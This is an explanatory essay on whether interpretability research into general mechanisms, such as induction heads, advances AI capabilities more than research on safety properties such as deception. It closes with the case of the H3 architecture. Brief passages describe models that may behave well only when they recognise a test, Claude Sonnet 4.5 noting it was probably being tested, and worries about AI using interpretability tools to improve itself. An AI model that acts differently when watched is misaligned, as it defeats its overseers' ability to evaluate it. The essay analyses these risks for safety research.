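# Whether Interpretability Research on General Mechanisms Advances AI Capabilities More Than Research on Safety Properties

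## What does the claim say, and how are the two kinds of research told apart?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the outputs are good, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's weights and the numbers it computes while it runs (its activations), and use them to explain or predict what it does.

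Much of this work aims to make AI safer. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that training could unintentionally make models able to deceive people or inclined to seek power, and that developers will have to understand their inner workings much better to deal with such risks. But the same understanding could help people build more capable models. Since the early 2020s, safety researchers have argued about which interpretability projects risk doing so.

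The claim is that interpretability research on general mechanisms advances AI capabilities more than research on safety properties does. One proposal is to distinguish the two kinds by what a project aims to learn. A project has a general-mechanism target if it aims to explain a computation that a model uses across many tasks, such as copying from earlier text. It has a safety-property target if it aims to find out whether a model has a particular property that matters for safety, such as deceiving its users or pursuing a hidden goal.

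Suppose a forecaster knows what each of two interpretability projects is trying to explain, but nothing about their methods, teams or publication plans. If the claim is right, the forecaster can predict better than chance which project is more likely to advance capabilities.

Versions of the claim come mostly from online discussion. One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023), a forum post about a language-model design that drew on interpretability work, contrasted two groups of researchers. Anthropic's group had tried to understand the transformer, the standard design for language models, and its training in general, while the other group had tried to understand "values and only values". The commenter thought this explained why Anthropic's findings had inspired capabilities papers while the other group's had led to a new way of controlling models. Shovelain and McKernon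 (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, draw the line slightly differently, between an AI's values and its plans. They think working out the values is much safer, because knowledge of how a system plans can be used to make it plan better.

The opposing view is that nobody can tell beforehand whether a piece of interpretability research will help capabilities more than safety. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) described interpretability as "one tech tree". On this view, understanding a network helps people align it and improve it in roughly equal proportion, and if an insight favours one side, the field may find out only years after publication. So two people can agree that interpretability has made models stronger and still disagree about the claim, because they disagree about whether the target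 of the research predicts its effect.

The claim is comparative, so it would be refuted by a record of safety projects making models stronger about as often as general ones, but not by a single such project. It also does not settle whether general research is worth doing, since a project can advance capabilities substantially and help safety even more. "More" could mean either more often or more in total. Another commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* observed that few capability advances last, so each case provides little information, yet a single advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. The two kinds of research might therefore produce equal numbers of advances, with nearly all the gain coming from one of them.

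### The parts of a transformer and the tools for reading them

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each *transformer layer* has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the list and leave the rest of it in place. If h is the activity entering a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

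h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention can bring information about "Eiffel" and "Tower" to the last position, and an MLP can then add a stored association with Paris. Because the model adds the outputs of these parts together, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to the answer.

An attention block has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and copies the values in those proportions. In "Mary dropped the glass because she was tired", a head at "she" might put a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other words, so the information it brings to "she"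 is mostly about Mary.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a well-known example, two attention heads continue a repeated phrase. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text and "Ada" has just appeared again, the first head has already recorded at "Lovelace" that the previous word was "Ada". The second, called an induction head, uses that record to copy "Lovelace" as the next word.

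A *feature* is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for a concept. It could be a single neuron, meaning one number in a layer's activity. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is high at the word "blue", close to zero elsewhere, and able to shift the output towards blue things when someone raises it. Real neurons seldom respond to only one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons.

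A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. To find out whether a layer carries information about the length of a sentence, a researcher records the layer's activity for many sentences of known length, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Success shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

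*Steering* changes the model's activity while it runs. If a researcher adds the "blue" direction at some layer and the model starts writing about blue things, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

Someone who trains a probe has to choose the concept beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* removes that need. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activity x as a sum,

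x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction, each f is its strength, and there may be millions of directions. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the use of many directions at once, so that only a few strengths differ from zero for any one token. Researchers then look at which texts activate a direction and give it a name. On a line of faulty program code, for example, the few active directions might include one for code and one for security flaws. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, lists "unsafe code", "bias", "deception" and "power-seeking" among the concepts that interpretability work has turned up inside a model.

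### What counts as capability spillover

Capability spillover is an improvement in what AI systems can do, or a reduction in the cost of training or running them, that comes from research done for understanding or safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such gains "capabilities externalities". In their example, a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety measure. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general ability, while model C is better on both. C's extra general ability is the externality. They advise researchers to measure both safety and general ability. For example, a researcher with a new method for detecting unusual inputs should report how well it detects them and whether it raises accuracy on a standard image recognition benchmark such as ImageNet.

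This procedure detects what a method does to the model being studied, but not what other people build after reading the paper. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents techniques for reading and steering concepts inside a model. In a checklist on the balance between safety and capabilities, it argues that the techniques do not broadly improve general capabilities because the underlying model is fixed and "has its behavior nudged". That is a fair answer about the steered model, but it leaves open whether someone else could use the same techniques to train a better one, which matters more for the claim about targets.

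Spillover takes several forms. A finding can suggest a better design, as with the architectural improvements that Bereska and Gavves say were inspired by the study of induction heads. A finding can also reduce the compute needed to run a model. Their example is the logit lens, a technique for reading a provisional prediction from a middle layer. If the prediction has already settled by that layer, computing the later layers is unnecessary.

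Developers can also use a finding to improve the training signal, by using readings of a model's internal activity as a reward or to filter training data. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Hobbhahn and Chan the example of using interpretability to help train models on human feedback, which he thought "easily boosts capabilities and alignment".

Interpretability research may also make AI easier to deploy. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect a better understanding of models to build trust and so open up safety-critical and ethically sensitive uses. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also presents the research as a route to wider adoption. Easier deployment fits the definition of a capability advance only loosely,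 because it widens the range of jobs people give to AI without making any model more able. It still matters to the claim, because safety-property research probably helps deployment more than research on general mechanisms does. A cautious buyer has more use for a reliable deception detector than for an account of how models copy text. The claim is therefore weaker if deployment counts as much as better designs than if it is left out.

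Many capabilities researchers are trying many things, so they would have made some of their discoveries even without reading an interpretability paper. The spillover that the research caused is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which may be an entire method or a few months. A citation shows only that the later researchers knew the earlier work. A statement that the work motivated them shows more, but not when someone would have had the idea anyway. Hobbhahn and Chan applied this counterfactual standard in 2023 when they judged that work interpreting concrete networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains", with two exceptions. One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* suggested that research might cause only a small share of the gains that follow it because, if a goal is easy to reach by many routes,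 one more route may not help at all.

The count also depends on what qualifies as interpretability research. Shovelain and McKernon lead with Chinchilla, a DeepMind result on how the size of a language model should grow with the available computing power, and Bereska and Gavves also list it. DeepMind got that result by training many models of different sizes and comparing how well they predicted text, which did not require looking inside them. If interpretability means using a model's internal activity and weights to explain what it does, Chinchilla should not be counted, and the case against general research loses one of its most impressive examples.

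Knowledge of a safeguard can also help people who want to weaken it, but that is misuse, a different harm from capability spillover.

### Sorting projects by their target

Applying the claim requires knowing whether a project studies general mechanisms or safety properties. A simple test is to ask whether the finding would still be interesting if the model were known to be safe. "Safe" here means only that the model does not deceive, pursue hidden goals or seek power, so a safe model may still be bad at arithmetic.

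The discovery of induction heads is clearly research on a general mechanism, because it is worth knowing how a model copies from earlier text whether or not the model is dangerous. Developing a deception probe is clearly research on a safety property, since the probe would have nothing to detect in a model known never to deceive.

A truthfulness probe, which separates true statements from false ones by the activity they produce in a model, does not fit clearly into either kind of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being confident to the right degree) and honesty. Honesty is a safety property, but improving accuracy advances general capabilities, and every user would want accuracy even from a perfectly safe model. A probe trained on true and false statements may be detecting either one, and readers can't tell which from the word "truthfulness" in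 a project's title. Labels also mislead elsewhere in safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024), which studied how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability, found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of it.

The sparse autoencoder is hard to classify for another reason, which is that it is a tool whose target depends on how someone uses it. The same set of directions can contain one for deception and thousands for grammar, geography and program code. Informed people have therefore classified this work differently. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a sparse coding scheme was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that would reveal overlapping features throughout the network. The commenter who favoured research on values expected a solution to superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders address, to do more harm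 than good.

A "yes" on the test shows that a finding is not only about safety, but it does not show that the mechanism is general. Nanda worked out in detail how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. That finding would be just as interesting in a safe model, yet Shovelain and McKernon think it unlikely to have direct applications to capabilities because it is so specific to one network. The claim concerns computations that a model uses across many tasks, and one small network's method for modular addition is not necessarily one of them.

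Part of the difficulty is that a project's target, its method and its product can all differ in kind.

| Project | Target | Method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | How a model copies from earlier text | Analysis of attention heads | Description of a circuit |
| Deception probe | Whether a model is deceiving | Classifier on internal activity | Detector |
| Truthfulness probe | Accuracy, honesty or both | Classifier on internal activity | Detector, or a direction for steering |
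| Sparse autoencoder | Set by the user | Splitting activity into features | Reusable set of features |

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two broad methods. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and then work out what each component does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. Reverse engineering corresponds only loosely to research on general mechanisms, and concept-based interpretability only loosely to research on safety properties. For example, a probe for sentence length starts from a chosen concept but has nothing to do with safety, while a team looking for a hidden goal might have to take much of the network apart to find it. In practice, the target doesn't determine the method either. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends starting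 every problem with the simplest available methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only when those fail.

The product matters because other people can use it for their own purposes. A team may develop a better way of training probes to catch deception, and a developer can then use the same method to reduce factual errors. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models, and he sees no good reason to treat that improvement as outside the field. If he is right, a forecaster who knows only a project's target is missing the part that others can reuse.

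## Why expect research on general mechanisms to spill over more?

Garrett Baker made the fullest argument for the claim in a 2023 comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, a language-model design whose developers credited Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration. Baker compared Anthropic's exploratory research with that of Team Shard, a small group studying how trained networks come to have values. Team Shard had produced activation additions, a form of steering in which researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts and add the difference between the activations back in while the model writes. Baker knew of no other new alignment method that had come out of interpretability ("alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The capabilities papers that used interpretability all seemed to him to rely on Anthropic's work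 on transformer circuits.

Baker's reasoning matters more than his two examples, which are not much evidence. Another commenter soon added a case that doesn't fit, recalling that a study of a small network trained on the board game Othello had inspired inference-time intervention, an alignment method meant to steer models toward being more truthful. The Othello study had nothing to do with values or deception. Baker himself thought that someone should compare the cases more carefully.

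### The argument step by step

Baker's argument has three premises:

1. General knowledge of how networks work has many easy uses, and most of those uses improve capabilities.
2. Improving capabilities is easier than improving alignment.
3. More people work on capabilities than on alignment.

If all three hold, people will mostly use exploratory research to build stronger models, because that is the easy way to use it. Research on a model's values, by contrast, is mostly easy to use for checking or changing those values.

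The premise about uses is plausible. Anyone designing a model has to decide how it will move information between positions, what it will store and how it will learn, and research on general mechanisms is about these things. Potts, defending interpretability against sceptics in 2025, even says that all major innovations derive from "extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave". Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, looks forward to "richer control over the training process itself" in its essay *On optimism for interpretability*. Both present the process that Baker warned about as a benefit, though neither compares general research with safety research.

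Hobbhahn and Chan, by contrast, thought most capability advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. But a commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a 2023 forum post, reported an argument that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which might lead capabilities researchers to look for ideas in interpretability.

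Baker asserted without argument that capability gains are easier. One reason to believe him is that capabilities researchers can usually check progress against a benchmark score, while alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as progress. As for the number of people, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, another forum post from 2023, guessed that there were 100,000 capabilities researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers, or more than 300 to one. The guess is rough and is based mainly on the fact that 30,000 people attended a single machine learning conference, but the premise would still be true if the ratio were wrong by a factor of ten.

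### An illustration with invented numbers

To see how the premises work together, suppose that a finding has some number of possible uses. For each use there is a chance that somebody tries it, and a chance that it works if they do. Then

expected gains = number of uses × chance that someone tries each × chance that it works

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two findings have ten possible uses each. The general finding has eight capability uses and two safety uses, while the targeted finding has one capability use and nine safety uses. More people work on capabilities, so suppose the chance that someone tries a use is 0.6 for capabilities and 0.2 for safety. Capability gains are also easier, so suppose the chance of success is 0.5 for capabilities and 0.25 for safety.

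| | General finding | Targeted finding |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capability gains | 8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.4 | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Expected safety gains | 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45 |

The general finding produces eight times as much capability spillover as the targeted one. If safety work were as easy and as popular as capabilities work, safety uses would also get 0.6 and 0.5. Expected safety gains would then rise to 0.6 for the general finding and 2.7 for the targeted one, but capability gains would not change, so the eightfold difference in spillover would remain. If instead each finding had five safety uses and five capability uses, both would produce 1.5 expected capability gains and the difference would disappear.

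So the comparison depends entirely on the premise about uses. The ease of capabilities work and the number of people doing it affect both findings alike. They support another of Baker's conclusions, that interpretability as a whole looks "net-bad" because capability gains will swamp safety gains. Someone could reject that conclusion and still think that general research spills over more.

The calculation also shows that the number of capability uses matters, not just their share. A targeted finding with eighty possible uses, a tenth of them for capabilities, would spill over as much as the general finding in the table. A general finding might also have hardly any practical uses. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would be "pretty surprised" if his modular addition work, which addresses general puzzles about learning but only in toy models, were directly useful for capabilities. If he is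 right, Baker's premise should cover only general mechanisms that matter in large models.

The table also oversimplifies by counting every gain as equal. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a forum post, distinguishes improvements within the current way of building models, such as better training settings, from discoveries that change it, such as a new architecture. One such discovery could outweigh hundreds of small improvements. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore expected a few publishing decisions to account for most of the effect, and warned that a researcher can learn little about the risk of a major publication from five harmless minor ones.

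The word "targeted" is also a problem. In a later reply, Baker explained that he meant research whose findings, if anyone ever uses them, will serve alignment. Targeted research in that sense spills over less by definition. Sorting projects by what they try to explain avoids that circularity. Baker also thought researchers could explore widely and report only the results that bear on the safety problem. That might well reduce spillover, but by changing what they publish, not what they study.

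### What economists found about basic research

Economists have long studied a similar premise. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) asked whether private firms would spend enough on basic science. Nelson described a spectrum of research. At the applied end, researchers try to solve a particular practical problem. Towards the basic end, their goals are looser, their results are harder to predict, and their advances often prove useful in distant fields. A firm with a narrow range of products can therefore use only a little of what it learns from basic research, and others get much of the benefit. Nelson concluded that firms would invest too little in basic research.

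A safety team studying general mechanisms is in much the same position as Nelson's narrow firm. It can apply only some of its discoveries to safety, and anyone who reads its papers can apply the rest. Nelson counted this benefit to outsiders as a reason to fund more research, but for a team worried about capabilities it is a drawback.

Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University versus Corporate Patents*, developed a way to measure how widely people use an invention. They looked at the later patents that cite a given patent, sorted those by technological field, and calculated

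G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one field's share of the citations. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention, four in electronics, three in medicine, two in optics and one in chemistry. Then G = 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70. If nine of the ten were in electronics and one in medicine, G would be 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The economists assumed that universities do more basic research than companies, and found that citations to university patents were indeed spread more widely. Companies' patents had a larger share of citations from the same owner's later patents, which suggests that companies kept more of the benefit for themselves.

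This supports the idea that more basic research finds a wider range of uses, but it doesn't show that those uses would favour capabilities, which Baker's argument depends on. Suppose someone sorted the papers that cite an interpretability finding into capabilities and safety. G would be zero if all of them were about capabilities or all of them were about safety, and 0.5 if they were evenly split. So the index measures how widely the citations are spread, but not which field they favour. Basic research also doesn't correspond closely to research on general mechanisms, because a project on how deception arises in neural networks could be as basic, in Nelson's sense, as one on how they copy text. And universities differ from companies in many ways besides how basic their research is, including how freely they share it.

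### Objections to the argument

A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* observed that if capability gains are easier because capabilities researchers have many routes to their goals, interpretability could matter *less* to them, since one more route may add nothing. The commenter added that a single workable route could be a huge help where it is hard to find any.

To illustrate how large the effect could be with more invented numbers, suppose capabilities researchers have ten independent routes to some goal, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent, so an eleventh such route raises the overall chance of success by less than one percentage point. Suppose safety researchers have only one route to their goal, with a 10 percent chance of success. A second independent route with the same chance raises their overall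 chance by nine points, about ten times as much as the eleventh capabilities route adds, even though it is only a third as likely to work.

The commenter was not sure how well this describes real research. One reason to doubt it is that capabilities research can succeed in many ways and to different degrees, so a way to make models cheaper is still worth finding after someone has found a way to make them more accurate. Even if the objection holds, it mostly counts against the view that interpretability does net harm. It weakens the comparison between targets less, because crowding among capabilities researchers shrinks the effect of both general and targeted findings.

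Baker rejected the extreme form of this objection, that interpretability researchers have almost no effect on capabilities because so many other people are working on them. In *d0themath's shortform*, his page of short posts, he predicted that all current attempts at mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, do far more for capabilities than for alignment. He predicted the same of scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Scalable oversight is safety research by any ordinary standard, so even Baker did not think a safety purpose was enough to keep spillover low.

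Chan and Nanda had also argued that advances inspired by interpretability were very unlikely to improve the leading models. In March 2024, after reading about Mamba, another model design whose paper cites the work on induction heads, Chan wrote that this argument "feels substantially weaker now". He still doubted that interpretability deserved much credit for Mamba, because studying how models perform on toy tasks was not a new idea.

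#### Problems that nobody foresaw

The commenter who raised the point about easy goals also objected that ambitious research is more likely to help with problems "you didn't know existed", though targeted research may solve its target problem faster. For example, a team looking for deception might never notice some other dangerous tendency.

In terms of the table, the general finding may have more safety uses than anybody can list today. If it had eight instead of two, capability uses would make up half of the total and not four fifths. The case for doing the research would improve considerably. But there would still be eight capability uses, so the amount of spillover would be the same. The objection is therefore a good reason to hesitate before following Baker's advice to concentrate on values, and a weak reason to reject his prediction. (General research presumably has unforeseen capability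 uses as well.)

Later work gives some support to his view that targeted work is faster. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that had influenced him. During safety tests, the model's answers sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of the test and then observed its behaviour, without first reverse-engineering the model. However, they already knew what to look for because of the remarks, so the case doesn't show how a targeted approach would handle a problem that left no such sign.

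#### Capability uses that grow with safety uses

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. They suggested that interpretability had produced few capability gains by 2023 because it lagged too far behind the leading models to be much use for anything.

If the ratio of capability uses to safety uses were the same for all research, Baker's conclusion would reverse, because the most useful safety research would also be the most dangerous. In the table, the general finding has four capability uses for every safety use. At that ratio, the targeted finding's nine safety uses would come with 36 capability uses, compared with eight for the general finding.

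Proportionality seems too strong a claim for individual findings. If researchers discover that one particular model has a hidden goal, that could be very valuable for safety without helping anyone build a better model. Proportionality is much more believable for tools, since a better method of reading a model's activity can help anyone who wants to read it. Hobbhahn and Chan did not apply it rigidly either, and held that the decision to publish depends mainly on how much a given piece of work helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. Nanda also expected the two kinds of benefit to go together, but he thought the interesting question was whether some research directions advance capabilities much more than others. Baker's claim is one answer to that question.

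Research on a safety topic could also have a capability use. One example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Safety researchers study it because a model that knows when it is being tested could behave well only then. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* feared that someone would use these researchers' findings to make models much more situationally aware. Another asked what interpretability would add, since people can study situational awareness by watching how models behave. The first replied that interpretability could supply inspiration, as it had for H3. Both were speculating, but their exchange suggests that the premise about uses is weakest when the safety property is itself an ability.

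#### Interpretable models that perform worse

Stephen Casper, another researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, observed that making a network more interpretable often makes it perform worse. For example, forcing a network's information through a narrow bottleneck or dividing the network into separate modules can make it easier to understand, but it then tends to do its task less well. Casper said that more interpretable models are less capable in most existing examples, though he allowed for exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures.

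Casper's observation applies to research that changes a model to make it easier to read. It gives a reason to expect little spillover from such methods, whether they target general mechanisms or safety properties. It does not apply to Baker's main example, induction heads, because Anthropic's researchers found them by analysing existing transformers, which does not make those models any worse. Casper also suspected that mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers working on either safety or capabilities.

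### If deep understanding is dangerous whatever its target

Some researchers think the depth of understanding matters more than its subject. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if interpretability research ever succeeded enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would start coming across serious capability improvements before that point.

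Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that aligning a model properly, or reliably detecting deception in it, probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C. The program would have to be about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, without using any training to set its numbers. He thought people with that level of understanding could probably improve models enormously, because developers had found the current designs largely by guesswork and it would be surprising if those designs were close to the best that the hardware and data allow.

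If he is right, choosing a safety target limits spillover only while the research is shallow. A team that wants a reliable deception detector would have to learn most of what a team studying general mechanisms learns. His argument depends on his estimate of the required depth, though, and that estimate is a guess. If a simple probe turned out to detect deception reliably, the team wouldn't need to understand GPT-2 well enough to write it by hand.

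One commenter on Soares's post argued that almost any effective alignment research is also capabilities research, since being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. This depends partly on how "capability" is defined. Steering a model more precisely makes it more useful, but it does not necessarily enable the model to solve harder problems.

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* adds a more specific danger, that AI systems could use interpretability tools on themselves. Shovelain and McKernon noted that people had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. They worried that a later model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself rapidly. A tool developed to find hidden goals could contribute to this as much as one developed to explain how models copy text.

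People who disagree about depth and target also tend to disagree about what to publish. If a project's target reliably predicted its spillover, researchers could publish safety-property work freely and hold back the rest. Baker proposed roughly this for one kind of general finding. He wanted researchers who locate the optimisation algorithms inside networks to share their results only with safety teams and others who would not use them to advance capabilities. Soares based his rule on what the research reveals. He encouraged researchers to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance capabilities, but to share it freely within a network of people across organisations who had promised not to use it that way. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publishing low-potential work widely.

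Secrecy also has drawbacks. A commenter replying to Soares argued that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everybody could easily look inside their models. Nanda also opposed strong secrecy and thought choosing good projects mattered more than deciding afterwards whether to publish them.

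Anthropic, whose work Baker used as his example of the exploratory approach, decides case by case what to publish. According to Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, the company considers no research area "blanket safe to publish" and weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, with a formal review for difficult cases.

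## Did the discovery of induction heads lead to better model designs?

Baker's main example begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which Anthropic published in March 2022. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers do in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text better. Although this is a general mechanism, they had safety reasons for studying it. A model that learns from its prompt is harder to anticipate, and they thought hidden optimisation might one day arise in the same way.

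Within two years, several teams building alternatives to the transformer had cited the induction heads paper when explaining their designs. Readers can check those teams' papers to see what each team took from it and what they could have found elsewhere.

### How two attention heads continue a pattern

An induction head continues patterns of the form A B … A, such as "Ada Lovelace" followed later by a second "Ada". An earlier head records at B that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies B as the likely next token. This works for any A and B, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain why a standard transformer needs two layers for this. Until the earlier head has copied A to B's position,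 that position and the second A share no information for the query to match. They also analysed how the circuit forms in a simplified two-layer model. Under assumptions such as starting with all weights at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, three of which make up the induction head.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models also use a looser version of the rule. If something similar to A was followed by something similar to B earlier in the text, the head predicts B after A. In translation, for example, A and its counterpart might be the same word in two languages.

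### The evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. When the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them.

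"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models with only attention layers. For large models, the evidence for "most" is correlational, and the paper notes that something else that develops at the same time could explain it. The paper measures in-context learning by how much prediction error falls as the model reads more of the text. Many people use the term for the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, which this measure doesn't isolate.

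In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on a recall task that it never learned. Its training error still dropped suddenly, much as it does when induction heads form, so such a drop does not prove that a model has a working induction head.

These doubts concern how much in-context learning the mechanism explains in large models, not whether it exists. A designer could use the finding without settling them, because the designer needed only a reason to think that a good language model must be able to look up what followed an earlier token.

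### A test that state space models failed

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. A state space model avoids this by carrying a memory of fixed size through the text. At each token u, it updates the memory x and computes an output y:

x_new = A·x_old + B·u

y = C·x_new + D·u

The model learns A, B, C and D during training and then uses the same values for every token. Suppose the memory is a single number, A is 0.5 and B is 1. If the inputs are 4, 0 and 0, the memory goes 4, 2, 1. The 4 fades at the same rate whether it represents a crucial name or a comma. Real models have much larger memories, but they still apply the same rule whatever the token is.

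By 2022 these models did well on audio and other continuous signals but lagged behind transformers on language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why with two small tests, which it connected to the argument of Olsson and colleagues. In the induction head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and must produce that key's value. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2.

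The researchers trained two-layer models of each design and measured their accuracy in percent:

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models could not remember the token that came after a particular event or compare tokens from different places in the text.

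### How H3 supplied the missing abilities

Their new layer, H3, combines two state space memories with multiplication. As in attention, it first computes queries Q, keys K and values V from the input. Its output is then

Q × memory( shift(K) × V )

The shift delays the key signal by one token, and the memory holds on to whatever enters it. Here is how one part of the layer, responsible for the key "a", could handle the sequence "a 3 c 5 a":

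| | a | 3 | c | 5 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift: was the previous token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the value, if any | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory (running total) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Q × memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first multiplication lets the 3 into memory because it came after "a", and keeps out the 5. The second outputs the 3 when "a" appears again. Other parts of the layer do the same for other keys. This closely resembles the transformer circuit. The shift records the previous token, as the earlier attention head does, and the second multiplication performs the induction head's match.

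H3 scored 100 percent on the induction head test and 99.8 percent on associative recall. Fu and colleagues then trained language models of about 125 million parameters on web text and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6. The other designs scored as follows, with and without two attention layers among their twelve:

| Design | No attention | Two attention layers |
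|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers. With two attention layers, the older Gated State Spaces design also beat the transformer, and H3's perplexity was only 0.2 lower than that design's. This makes sense if attention layers can do the recall themselves, because the H3 layer then adds an ability the model already has.

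The H3 models that drew interest were hybrids that combined H3 with attention. The largest had 2.7 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. H3 without attention did much worse on practical tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4 percent without worked examples, while a comparable transformer averaged 50.8 percent and the hybrid 53.9 percent.

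Part of the speed also came from FlashConv, a method the team developed for running state space models efficiently on graphics processors. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes FlashConv as a direct precursor of later hardware-aware methods. The team based FlashConv on signal processing and knowledge of the hardware, not on induction heads.

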